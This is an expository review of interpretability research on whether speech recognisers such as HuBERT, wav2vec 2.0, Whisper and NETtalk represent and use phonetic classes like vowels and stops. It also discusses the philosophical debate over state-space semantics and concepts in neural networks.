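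Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English and reported HuBERT's results by sound class. On a scale from 0 to 1, probes for identifying phones scored 0.13 to 0.25 across the classes after 100 training steps, and 0.5 to 0.6 after 10,000. After that the classes diverged. Stops were among the best at the end of the first round, at 0.69, but were the worst in the second-round network, at 0.71. Affricates, such as the "ch" in "chin", gained most and finished at 0.78. Tanibata and colleagues suggest that affricates benefit from the second-round network's wider context. By that reasoning stops should have benefited too, since neighbouring vowels carry much of the evidence for them, but the researchers don't explain why stops improved so little.

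The training target determines where in the network phones are easiest to find. After 250,000 steps, the best layer for naming phones was the fifth in first-round HuBERT and the ninth in second-round HuBERT. The two networks had the same architecture, data and amount of training, but different clusters to predict. The Dutch networks showed a similar pattern. Phone structure faded in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, whose targets stay close to the sound. It remained strong in second-round HuBERT, whose targets came from a network that had already begun to sort phones. The difference in targets probably helps explain why Choi and colleagues found the most successful analogies in the last layer of HuBERT and WavLM but in the middle of wav2vec 2.0.

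Even small changes to the targets have some effect. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a related model whose targets give each frame a probability for every cluster. When they scrambled which clusters received the smaller probabilities, phone accuracy fell in all three training runs, by 0.12 to 1.55 percentage points.

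## Whether the recogniser uses the sound classes

A recogniser's activations can separate stops from fricatives even if it doesn't use that separation to produce its transcript. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (1, 5) for [p] and (3, 0) for [s], and the rest of the network outputs s when the first unit exceeds 2 and p otherwise. Most of the distance between the two sounds comes from the second unit, and a probe could distinguish them using that unit alone. But setting the second unit to 0 would not change the transcript. Clustering, RSA and probes cannot detect this because they measure the layer's activations but not how the rest of the network uses them.

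Training does little to make a network discard information it doesn't need. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on the encoder of Whisper, a widely used recogniser whose encoder processes the sound and whose decoder writes the text. The probes identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, although a transcript doesn't record it. Whisper may still use this information, because gender could help it interpret formants.

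Audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, provide a clearer case. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested whether four of these models could tell questions from statements, or one emotion from another, when the words were nearly the same. In eight of the 11 combinations of model and contrast, the later layers clearly encoded the correct category. In seven of those eight, hearing the recording improved the answers less than a written note about the intonation or emotion did.

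Evidence that the recogniser uses a sound class therefore has to connect the class to the output. The first section described a direct test, which erases the difference between stops and vowels in the activations and checks the transcript for confusions between them. This test would also need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough change ruins the transcript.

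### Tracing the output to the spectrogram

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input, or each unit, contributes to an output. Some calculate gradients, as Krug and colleagues did to mask their activation profiles. Others alter the input and record how the output changes.

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, took the second approach with a recogniser of a common modern design. Its encoder is a Conformer, which adds convolution to a Transformer, and its decoder outputs words or word pieces from a list of 8,000. Their attribution method, SPES, groups the points of a spectrogram by energy, which helps to separate a vowel's harmonics from noise. It masks each group with a probability of one half, repeats this 20,000 times, and scores each point by how much masking it affects the prediction of a given word piece. The researchers kept the highest-scoring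 3% of points for each word.

They ran the recogniser on 3,150 TIMIT recordings of 450 sentences, each read by seven speakers. It got 6.69% of the words wrong. They analysed only the 2,191 recordings that it transcribed perfectly, so that they could match each written word to TIMIT's phone boundaries.

The first measure was coverage, the share of a phone's frames that contained at least one high-scoring point. Coverage was close to 100% for vowels, so the recogniser relied on nearly their whole length. The hissing fricatives, such as /s/ and the "sh" of "ship", had higher coverage than the average for a word, while the weaker fricatives /f/, /v/ and the "th" of "thin" had lower coverage. In stops, the release mattered more than the closure.

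The researchers then measured how often the high-scoring points fell on the frequencies that phoneticians use to identify a sound. These are the formants of a vowel and the strongest frequency of a fricative or a stop's burst.

| Acoustic property | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| F1, average over vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| F2, average over vowels | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| F3, average over vowels | 46.5% | 47.2% |
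| F4, average over vowels | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Peak of the "sh" of "ship" | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Peak of /s/ | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Peak of /f/ | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| Burst of /t/ | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Burst of /k/ | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Burst of /p/ | 22.1% | 22.0% |

The match varied widely between vowels. For men, it was 96.5% for F1 and 97.1% for F2 in the vowel of "cat", but only 55.2% for both in /u/. Fucci and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they suggest that when F1 is very low, the high-scoring points may shift towards the pitch of the voice. The figures for /f/ are low because its energy is spread over many frequencies, with no clear peak. The recogniser still identified these sounds correctly, so it must have used other evidence, perhaps the formants of the neighbouring vowels.

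F1 and F2 usually contain most of a vowel's energy and most of the information about which vowel it is. The study doesn't compare them with equally loud points elsewhere in the spectrum, so part of their lead over F3 and F4 may come from loudness.

These results show that the recogniser uses acoustic cues, but not whether it uses sound classes. A recogniser that matched whole words against stored sound patterns, with no internal grouping of vowels or stops, would also depend on F1 and F2, because "bit" and "bat" differ there. Fucci and colleagues found that the recogniser relied on the same frequencies for voiced and voiceless stops made at the same place, such as /p/ and /b/. This doesn't establish a phonetic class, because the bursts of these stops are alike and a word matcher would show the same pattern. The study therefore doesn't establish that sound classes are present, learned or used.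 It does rule out the possibility that the recogniser gets its words right while ignoring the cues phoneticians consider important.

### Units shared by similar phones

Removing units comes closer to testing whether the network uses the sound classes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for units to remove in MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes mel spectrograms as input. Each of its Transformer layers includes a set of 3,072 units. They counted a unit as active in a frame if its activation was among the largest 1% in that set, which makes about 31 active units per frame. A unit belonged to a phone's pattern if it was active in more than 1% of that phone's frames. Chance alone would give 1%, so even a slight preference for the phone was enough.

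Similar phones shared many of these units. When Lin and colleagues mapped the patterns in two dimensions, the nasals lay close together, as did the diphthongs, and [r], [l], [w] and [y] lay between the vowels and the other consonants. Vowels, voiced consonants and voiceless consonants formed three groups, which were tightest in the eighth layer. This is good evidence that the classes are present, because the method doesn't train a classifier. The researchers compared several trained networks but no untrained one, so it is unclear how much of the sharing MelHuBERT learned.

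They then defined a set of units for each group. A vowel unit, for instance, had to belong to the patterns of at least 80% of the vowels, but not to those of at least 80% of the consonants in either group. They defined units for men's and women's voices in a similar way.

Researchers have run almost exactly the experiment needed to test whether a recogniser uses sound classes, but for gender. In a network trained to identify speakers, they erased the contribution of the units for one gender and measured how many percentage points the error rate rose.

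| Units erased | Rise in errors for men | Rise in errors for women |
|---|---|---|
| Units for men | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Units for women | 4.1 | 18.58 |

Erasing the units that matched a group of speakers mostly harmed the network's identification of that group, so the network does use these units to identify those speakers. Lin and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for phones, which would be to erase the vowel units from a recogniser and check whether it then makes mistakes mainly on vowels.

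For phones, they kept the relevant units and removed others. In one test they removed about 80% of the units in these wide sets, spared those for phones, gender and pitch, and retrained the network on its original task. Phone recognition declined less than when they simply removed the units with the smallest weights. In another test, they cut a network trained to recognise phones down to about 5% of its units, retraining it as they went. Sparing the phone units helped there too.

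This is weak evidence that the recogniser uses the sound classes. The spared units helped phone recognition more than units chosen by weight, but retraining lets the remaining units take over the work of those removed. The first test also spared the units for all three properties at once, and neither test shows that the vowel units matter more for vowels than for consonants.

### Phoneme features in Whisper and HuBERT

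Instead of single units, some researchers edit the features of a sparse autoencoder, like the one Parra trained on HuBERT. It calculates them from a layer's activations x as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ sets most features to zero, and rebuilds the activations as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. A researcher can change one feature, rebuild the activations and pass them on to the next layer.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of a small Whisper and a base-sized HuBERT. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame. They gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the labelled frames in which the feature was active. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper's last encoder layer and 89% for HuBERT's.

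These scores can be high even when the individual features are imprecise. If features labelled /p/, /b/ and /s/ are all active, the frame counts as correct for any of the three phonemes. Three features that are each right half the time, with independent errors, would give a correct frame 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The result shows that features aligned with phonemes exist, but it is little evidence of how precise they are.

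Aparin and colleagues also tried to remove a sound from HuBERT's last layer. They used recordings of five people saying the names of the letters, and ranked the features by how well they distinguished the vowel letter A from the others. They then removed features in that order and trained a new classifier after each removal. They had to remove 1,152 features, 19% of the total, to erase A almost completely. The other vowels remained fairly easy to recognise until more than 27% of the features were gone.

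Yet just one or two of the top features were enough to recognise a vowel. The information is therefore highly redundant, which makes it hard to interpret an experiment where removing features has no effect. A recogniser could depend on the difference between vowels and still transcribe normally after losing the best vowel features, because hundreds of others carry the same information. The figure of 1,152 is also uncertain. A classifier with a standard penalty on large weights failed after only 160 to 400 removals, while the unpenalised one had more features than training examples and was unstable.

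Since the score came from a new classifier, the experiment shows that HuBERT's activations contain information about the sound that partly separates it from other vowels. HuBERT doesn't produce transcripts by itself, so there was no transcript to show whether it uses this information.

The steering experiment in the same study did involve a working recogniser, but it targeted false speech detection rather than phonetic categories. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found 100 features that predicted this error and shifted them in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% on average over three collections of non-speech sounds, while the word error rate on clean speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Whisper's speech detection therefore depends on activations that these features describe. Tripling the shift raised the word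 error rate to 98.4%, so a ruined transcript is poor evidence that a recogniser used the particular information an experimenter changed.

### Changing activations and reading the transcript

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shifted a sound class inside a recogniser and counted the resulting confusions in its transcript. Choi and colleagues shifted voicing and other phonetic features in WavLM, but judged the effect from a vocoder's output. The steering in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) and *AudioSAE* concerns false output. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) measures word error rates, but the direction it adds represents the transcription task rather than a sound. According to *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), work with sparse autoencoders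 on speech has mainly analysed the features the autoencoders find.

The closest match is a slightly older study, *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024). Speakers saying "clean pan" often close their lips early for the [p] and produce "clea[m] pan", but listeners still hear "clean". The study tested a wav2vec 2.0 network, further trained to transcribe speech into letters, on recordings in which the speaker made this change completely. The network often wrote "clean" too. It restored the intended consonant more often before words that naturally cause the change, such as "pan", than before words that don't, such as "spoon", where it still did so 40% of the time.

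Probes trained to tell /n/ from /m/ suggested that the network restores an n in its later layers. When it did so, the probes favoured /m/ in the earlier layers and /n/ in the later ones. When it wrote m instead, they favoured /m/ throughout.

The researchers then took a recording of "thi[m] packet", which the network transcribed as "thin packet", and one of "thi[m] leaflet", which it transcribed as "thim leaflet". They ran the second recording again, replacing the output of one component at a time with what the same component had produced for the first. In layers 1 to 5, swapping the output of a layer's feedforward part (the part that Lin and colleagues studied) over the seven frames around the [l] of "leaflet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin", but swapping a single frame was not. From layer 6 on, a swap worked only at the frames of "thim", so by then the network had passed the information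 about the following sound to those frames. Two attention heads, components that move information between time steps, seemed to do this.

Swapping the whole of "leaflet" had no more effect than swapping its first consonant, which suggests that the effect comes from the sound itself rather than from a memorised word pair. Memorisation was a possible explanation because "thin packet" occurs three times in the network's training transcripts and "thin leaflet" never does.

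The transcript therefore depends on activations that carry information about a single phone, but this does not show whether the network treats that phone as a member of a class. [p] and [l] differ in place, manner and voicing, and the swap transfers all three differences along with everything else that distinguishes the two recordings. If the lip closure is what matters, activations from [b] or [m] should also turn "thim" into "thin", while those from [t] should not. Pouw and colleagues did not make that comparison, which would make their method a test of whether the network uses place of articulation.

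The effect also rests on few examples. The researchers repeated the analysis on several other pairs and found the same pattern in the feedforward parts, but the attention heads that mattered varied from pair to pair. The transcripts also changed easily, and in other carrier sentences the network wrote "thim packet", "thin leaf let" and "then leaflet".

Context can also override a sound that the network has detected. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would be more likely. Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of individual components with those produced by white noise, which made Whisper write the recorded word in 136 of the 153 cases. Noise can't have supplied the missing /l/, so the evidence for it must already have been in the network, outweighed by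 the context.

Here the phonetic information was present but did not determine the output. Such cases may be less common than they appear, because a case seems to have counted as restored if a swap in any one of the many components worked. When two words are nearly tied, almost any disturbance could change which one the recogniser outputs.

More generally, an edit that changes the output shows that the output *can* depend on the edited activations, but it may not depend on them in ordinary use. Before the edit, Peng and Nuchged's audio-language models made little use of intonation and emotion in their answers. Yet adding the direction for one category to their activations usually pushed their answers towards that category. The edit mostly biased the answers in this way and did not restore the right answer for each recording. Swapping activations between two recordings is less open to this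 objection, because the network itself produced the inserted activations in response to real speech.

### Clustering and word error rate

If recognisers use sound classes, those with clearer classes might make fewer mistakes. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* (Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes a small comparison of this kind. Its recogniser has an older design, in which a network labels each frame and a separate program finds the words. The network chooses from 6,027 labels, nearly all of which are stages of a phone in a particular context. It has five hidden layers of 1,000 units, followed by a bottleneck layer of 26. The researchers trained the recogniser on 200 hours of BBC television.

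They scored the layers with the Davies–Bouldin index. Let s_i be the average distance of the items in cluster i from its centre, d_ij the distance between the centres of clusters i and j, and K the number of clusters. In its standard form the index is

DB = (1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} (s_i + s_j) / d_ij,

and lower is better. Two clusters with a spread of 1 each and centres 4 apart score 0.5, and doubling the spread raises the score to 1. The researchers scored each occurrence of a phone separately, so unlike the scores for activation profiles, theirs reflect how much the examples of a phone vary.

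On 400 words from one speaker, the phones clustered by identity, manner and place of articulation, and the vowels by tongue position. For every layer and type of label, the true labels scored better than all 5,000 random shufflings, so the clustering was well beyond chance. Clustering generally improved with depth and was best in the bottleneck layer for most types of label. This suggests that training sharpened the classes, but there was no untrained network for comparison.

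Wingfield and colleagues point out that the training labels did not include articulatory features. This is true of the phone being labelled but not entirely true of its context, because the standard algorithm for defining such labels merges contexts using phonetic questions, such as whether the next sound is a nasal.

Based on recordings of people's brains, the researchers thought the bottleneck might work better in an earlier layer. They trained three more networks with the bottleneck moved and one with no bottleneck, all with about 5 million weights.

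| Position of the bottleneck | Word error rate, television speech | Word error rate, 400 single words |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 (original) | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Layer 6 | 32.4% | 6.3% |
| Layer 5 | 32.3% | 5.8% |
| Layer 4 | 33.5% | 7.3% |
| None | 32.3% | 5.8% |

The networks with the bottleneck in layer 5 or 6 had the tightest clusters and, among the four with a bottleneck, the fewest errors. Clustering was generally worse with the bottleneck in layer 4, which also gave the most errors.

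Four networks are very few for a correlation, and the differences between them are small. On the single words, the best network got only about six more right out of 400 than the worst. Moving the bottleneck also changes much else in a network, so a position that makes training easier could improve both the clusters and the transcripts without one causing the other. The network with no bottleneck matched the best of the others on both tests, so that accuracy doesn't require a bottleneck of 26 well-organised units. Wingfield and colleagues give clustering scores only for the networks with a bottleneck, and it would be useful to know whether the fifth network had equally clear classes.

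The study is therefore evidence that the classes are present, but only weak evidence that the recogniser uses them. Belinkov and Glass's comparison of two DeepSpeech2 networks is evidence against use, since phones were harder to decode from the recurrent layers of the network that transcribed better.

Comparing one network before and after it learns to transcribe avoids some of these problems. Shen and colleagues did this with wav2vec 2.0, predicting its activations from known features of the speech. In the upper layers, phonetic features contributed more after training on transcripts, and acoustic features contributed less. Learning to transcribe therefore seems to reward phonetic information. But when Lin and colleagues trained MelHuBERT further to recognise phones, the grouping into vowels, voiced consonants and voiceless consonants hardly became tighter. The networks and measures differ,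 but both results make sense if transcription mainly rewards telling individual phones apart rather than grouping them.

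## Whether similar activations amount to having a concept

Even if an experiment showed that a recogniser uses the difference between vowels and stops to write its transcripts, whether it has anything like a concept of a vowel would remain an open question. Philosophers argued over a similar question in the 1990s, and one of their examples was a small network that separated vowels from consonants although it had never received a sound.

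*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that did the reverse of speech recognition. It turned English spelling into codes for speech sounds, which a synthesiser could play aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and was trained to output the code for the middle letter's phoneme. NETtalk had 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 adjustable weights. After training on the 1,000 most common English words, it got 95% of their phonemes right. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the same words, got 77% right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, so it had learned regularities of English spelling as well as particular words.

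Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activations of the 80 hidden units over all occurrences of each letter-sound pair, such as c with /k/. They clustered the resulting 79 vectors by Euclidean distance with complete linkage. The top division of the tree separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Below it, vowels grouped mainly by letter, and consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights learned quite different weights but produced nearly the same tree.

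### How much of the split came from the codes and the spelling

NETtalk's output codes consisted largely of phonetic features. The code for /p/ was "unvoiced, labial, stop" and for /b/ "voiced, labial, stop", while vowels had a feature for tongue height that ordinary consonants lacked. The circularity objection therefore applies fully, because the targets already contained the classes that the clustering found.

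Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this problem by giving each phoneme its own output unit. After training on about 16,000 words, the new network got 90% of the phonemes right in 1,000 new words. Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 48 phonemes and clustered the averages. Vowels and consonants still separated, with two exceptions, but the consonants now grouped mostly by letter. The first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" clustered together, apparently because the letter t can be used in spelling each of these sounds. The original network's phonetic grouping of consonants may therefore have come from its output codes, although the two analyses averaged over different things.

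The vowels, by contrast, divided into front and back vowels and then by tongue height, although the new targets did not describe the tongue. Rosenberg attributed much of this grouping to the spellings in the dictionary. The vowels of "beat" and "bit" are both often spelled with e or i, and those of "boot" and "book" with o or u. Rosenberg used linear regression to predict textbook values for tongue position, once from the hidden activations and once from a table of how often each letter spells each vowel.

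| Source of the prediction | Correlation with front–back position | Correlation with tongue height |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Spelling frequencies | 0.95 | 0.79 |

With only ten vowels and three or four predictors, correlations this high are not hard to get, and the correlation of 0.79 was not statistically significant. Still, spelling alone gives nearly the whole front–back order. Rosenberg suggested that recovering height requires information from several letters at once, which the hidden layer can combine but the table cannot.

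NETtalk represents vowels as points arranged by how English spells them. A speech recogniser may arrange its vowels in much the same way, but because of their formants. If the two arrangements match, do the networks have the same concepts?

### A concept as a place in a space

According to the philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, a concept is a position or region in the space of a layer's activations, and concepts with similar meanings lie close together. Churchland's *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) illustrates the idea with a space of faces, whose dimensions stand for properties such as nose width, and with the 79 points in the activation space of NETtalk's hidden layer. Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) mentions some psychological evidence for the view, namely that people largely agree about which things are similar and that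 they identify a word faster after a related one.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore criticised Churchland's view in a 1992 book and several later papers. Part of their objection is that Churchland defined similarity of concepts only within a single space. NETtalk's hidden layer has 80 units and many recognisers have layers of 512, so it makes no sense to ask whether a vowel has the same position in both. Even if two networks had the same number of units, the first unit in one need not correspond to the first unit in the other. The same problem arises when comparing two people, because their brains differ in their neurons and connections.

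The other part of the objection would stand even if everyone shared one space. Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that two things that are similar but not identical are always similar in some respect, and it matters which. If one dimension of the face space stood for the person's weight instead of the width of the nose, different faces would count as alike. The sound [b] is like [p] in place of articulation and like [d] in voicing. An activation vector mixes these respects with the effects of the speaker and the neighbouring sounds, in proportions set by the network's weights. The distances between vectors don't determine which respect is the meaning, so a standard of content has to come from somewhere else.

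Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity can account for meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "is dead" is not true of someone in that state. Likewise, the French network clusters the glide /w/ with the vowel /u/, but "this is a vowel" is still false of /w/.

### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell replied to the first part of the objection in the 1998 paper and at greater length in 2000. They proposed comparing the distances between activations rather than their positions, which is essentially RSA between two networks given the same stimuli. The result does not change if one space is shifted, rotated, reflected or enlarged, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

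Two invented networks show how this works.

| | Two hidden units | Three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| [p] | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| [b] | (5, 0) | (1, 1, 11) |
| Vowel of "cat" | (0, 12) | (1, 25, 1) |
| Distance from [p] to [b] | 5 | 10 |
| Distance from [p] to the vowel | 12 | 24 |
| Distance from [b] to the vowel | 13 | 26 |

Every distance in the second network is twice the corresponding distance in the first, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the activations have nothing obvious in common.

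Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in several codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three codes gave the measured light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or smooth bumps of activity. A fourth gave only the sample's number in the list, which was informative because the list was sorted by colour. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units and used only two codes, the list numbers and the full measurements at 61 wavelengths.

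| Networks compared | Correlation between hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Different codes for the measured light | above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Measured light and list number, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The result is clear for networks with different numbers of units. Their hidden distances correlated only about 0.2 to 0.3 with the input distances, so the hidden layers had not simply copied their input. The evidence is weaker for networks with different input codes, because the decimal and bump codes already correlated almost perfectly before any training, and the binary code correlated about 0.6 with both. When the inputs really differed, the correlation in the second experiment fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

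All the networks also learned the same five labels. If each network grouped its activations into a tight cluster for each colour and spaced the clusters fairly evenly, any two networks would correlate highly, whatever else they had learned about colour. The agreement between networks may therefore reflect the shared labels, and the same may be true of recognisers trained to name phones.

### What the distances leave out

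The result answers the part of the objection about different units, since we can now compare two layers with no common dimensions and measure how well they match. It doesn't settle the part about content, although Churchland called it "a decisive answer" to the objection.

If we rename the three points in the second network above red, orange and blue, the distances stay the same and so does the correlation of 1, but one network now sorts sounds and the other sorts colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such absurd matches by pairing only points that the same stimulus produced. Much of the meaning then comes from the pairing. We know that a point stands for [p] because a recording of [p] produced it, and the distances show only how the network arranges the sounds we have identified this way.

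Churchland accepted something like this by 1998, holding that a point gets its content both from its position among the other points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Fodor and Lepore ask why the positions are then needed. If causal relations to the world can give content to a dimension such as redness, they could also give the concept DOG its content directly. Fodor himself holds that they do. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, defines Fodor's theory as the claims that lawful relations between mind and world wholly determine what a concept is about and that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure.

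Fodor and Lepore also point out that a match of structure doesn't settle how much two concepts can differ and still count as the same. Suppose two people's concepts of a rock agree on hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also thinks of rocks as more alive than turtles. Embedding the smaller space in the larger one preserves the agreement on the first three dimensions, yet it seems wrong to say the two people share a concept. Similarly, a recogniser for Mandarin has to track the pitch of a vowel to tell words apart, and an English one does not. If their activations for vowels correlated at 0.8, we could not tell from that alone whether both had the concept of a vowel.

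Shea tries to supply the missing standard in the thesis *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. On Shea's account, clusters of points carry content, and single units have none of their own. A cluster represents a property that its members share, that distinguishes them from the members of other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's output. The account allows for error, as a theory of concepts must, because a network that places an [s] in the stop cluster has misrepresented it. On this account, Laakso and Cottrell's test of matching distances gives good evidence of shared content when networks are trained on the same samples and outputs. But networks could have clusters with the same content and arrange them differently. Townsend (2023) has since extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare Shea's account, Churchland's and several others across networks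 with varied settings.

Shea acknowledges a drawback of the proposal, which is that the clusters get their content from the outputs, and the outputs get theirs from the people who built the network. A speech recogniser's outputs are letters, so a cluster of [p], [t] and [k] represents whatever these sounds share that helps to choose the letter. That could be the blocking of the airflow or a silence followed by a burst. Shea rules out artificial combinations such as "red or blue or green or yellow", but both of these properties are natural, and they nearly always occur together in ordinary speech.

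### The same distances from different computations

Two networks that respond to different properties can have the same similarity structure if those properties go together in the test recordings. Suppose that one network's hidden layer has a single unit that measures how regular the vibration in a sound is, and another's has a single unit that measures loudness. If the sounds with more regular vibration are also louder, both units can have similar activations for the same pairs of sounds.

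| Test set | Sound | Vibration unit | Loudness unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Vowel of "cat" | 9 | 9 |
| First | Vowel of "tea" | 8 | 8 |
| First | [p] | 1 | 1 |
| First | [t] | 2 | 2 |
| Second | Vowel spoken normally | 9 | 9 |
| Second | Same vowel, played faintly | 9 | 1 |
| Second | Same vowel, whispered and amplified | 1 | 9 |
| Second | [p] | 1 | 1 |

On the first set, the two networks have identical distances, so their RSA correlation is 1, and both separate vowels from stops perfectly. On the second set, the correlation is −0.5. The vibration unit gives the whispered vowel the same value as [p], and the loudness unit gives the faint vowel the same value as [p]. A listener would hear all three sounds as vowels, so neither network sorts vowels as people do, and the first set could not have shown this.

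Vision researchers have had this trouble with RSA. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn against reading too much into RSA scores. In a later version, they note that comparisons of neural networks with the primate visual system have produced contradictory findings. They attribute such contradictions to wrong inferences about mechanism, which are easy to make when complex systems process stimuli with many properties.

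They criticize what people infer from RSA, not the calculation. Someone who says only that two layers have similar distances for these recordings has made no mistake. Developers have improved the distance measures and the statistics, but this cannot help with the invented example, where the first correlation is already exact. Better test sounds can help. The second set works because it separates vibration from loudness, much as Martin and colleagues used the stop in "speak" to separate sound from phoneme.

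A correlation between phonetic labels and the distances between a network's activations also calls for caution, because it could partly reflect loudness. Labels that separate vowels from stops also separate most loud sounds from quiet ones.

### Noise with the activations of speech

A researcher who picks test sounds by hand has to guess which properties the network might confuse. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search without guessing, by making metamers for networks. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in some system. For example, two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow are metamers for a human eye.

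Researchers played a recording to a network and stored the activations at one stage. They then changed white noise in small steps, keeping the network's weights fixed, until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They counted this as a success only if the activations matched far more closely than those of random pairs of recordings, on three different measures, and the network gave the new sound the same label as the original. Because each stage depends only on the one before it, a match at one stage carries over to all later ones, though earlier stages can still differ.

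The speech experiment used two networks trained to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Both begin with a fixed simulation of the ear's frequency analysis, followed by convolution layers. Twenty people listened to the metamers and chose from the same 793 words, so a guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. If a network discarded only information that people also discard, the listeners should have recognised its metamers as the original words. They often recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resemble the original recordings. Their accuracy dropped markedly for metamers from the late stages, which sounded like noise, although the networks still recognised the words.

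Feather and colleagues tested whole words, not vowels or stops, but their result bears on every measure of sound classes that relies on activations alone. The noise and the speech have nearly the same vectors at the matched stage, so a probe that finds a vowel in the speech would very probably find one in the noise. A late cluster of vowels in such a network also includes sounds in which nobody hears a vowel.

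Visual networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the problem may not be specific to one training method. For the speech networks, the researchers tried adversarial training, which trains the network on sounds with small changes calculated to make it fail. People recognised the resulting metamers better in four of five cases when the changes were made to the sound wave, and better still when they were made to the simulated ear's output. Many metamers from late layers were still unrecognisable.

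Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which often failed to recognise them. The metamers that other networks did recognise tended to be the ones people could recognise too. Much of a network's insensitivity to differences between sounds therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, not required by the task. This is a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's method, because two networks could arrange natural recordings in much the same way and still differ greatly in which other sounds they treat as the same.

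Standard comparisons with the brain did not reveal the problem. The researchers measured how well 17 speech networks predicted brain scans of eight people listening to natural sounds. Across the auditory cortex, how well a network predicted the scans was almost uncorrelated with how recognisable its metamers were (−0.06). In the region most responsive to speech, the correlation was 0.58, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Using RSA instead led to similar conclusions.

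One could reply that nobody ever encounters these noises, and that a category can work well for speech without excluding every strange sound a computer can construct. People may also have metamers that would seem just as absurd to another listener. Nobody can rule this out, because finding them would require access to all the activations, which no one has for a brain. *MAME*, a later study of vision, uses people's judgments in the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues answer that changes in training and design reduced the oddities, so a system that recognises words need not have so many of them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people have no such metamers.

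The metamer test can show that a network's categories differ from ours, but not that the network has categories at all. A network that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be the original sounds.

### What "understands speech sounds" can mean

In the weakest sense, a network understands speech sounds if it sorts them. Vowels produce one range of activations and stops another, and a new recording of either usually falls in the right range. Clustering, ABX tests, RSA and probes all provide evidence about this sorting. But the sorting may rely on something other than how a vowel sounds. NETtalk sorted vowels from consonants by their spelling, and the invented loudness unit sorts vowels from stops unless the speech is whispered. To find out whether a network sorts vowels, and not loud or regular sounds, researchers have to test it on quiet or irregular vowels, or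 on other sounds that are loud or regular.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the sorting to recognise words. A network's mistakes are some evidence for this. Rosenberg's network mostly confused vowels with other vowels, as one would expect if the division in its hidden layer guided its output, but similar spellings could also explain those mistakes. The erasure test described earlier, which looks for confusions between vowels and stops in the transcript, would give better evidence.

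People do more with phonetic categories than group similar sounds. Fodor and Lepore require a concept to keep its content across combinations, as "brown" does in "brown dog" and "brown cat", and to support reasoning. English speakers use the category of vowels in this way when they put "an" before a vowel and "a" before a consonant. Someone who hears the invented words "eeb" and "teeb" will say "an eeb" and "a teeb", and would apply the same rule to a foreign vowel or stop. The recogniser that Bharadwaj and colleagues built on WavLM can name phones missing from its labelled data, which is a start, but applying a rule to a new sound takes more than naming it.

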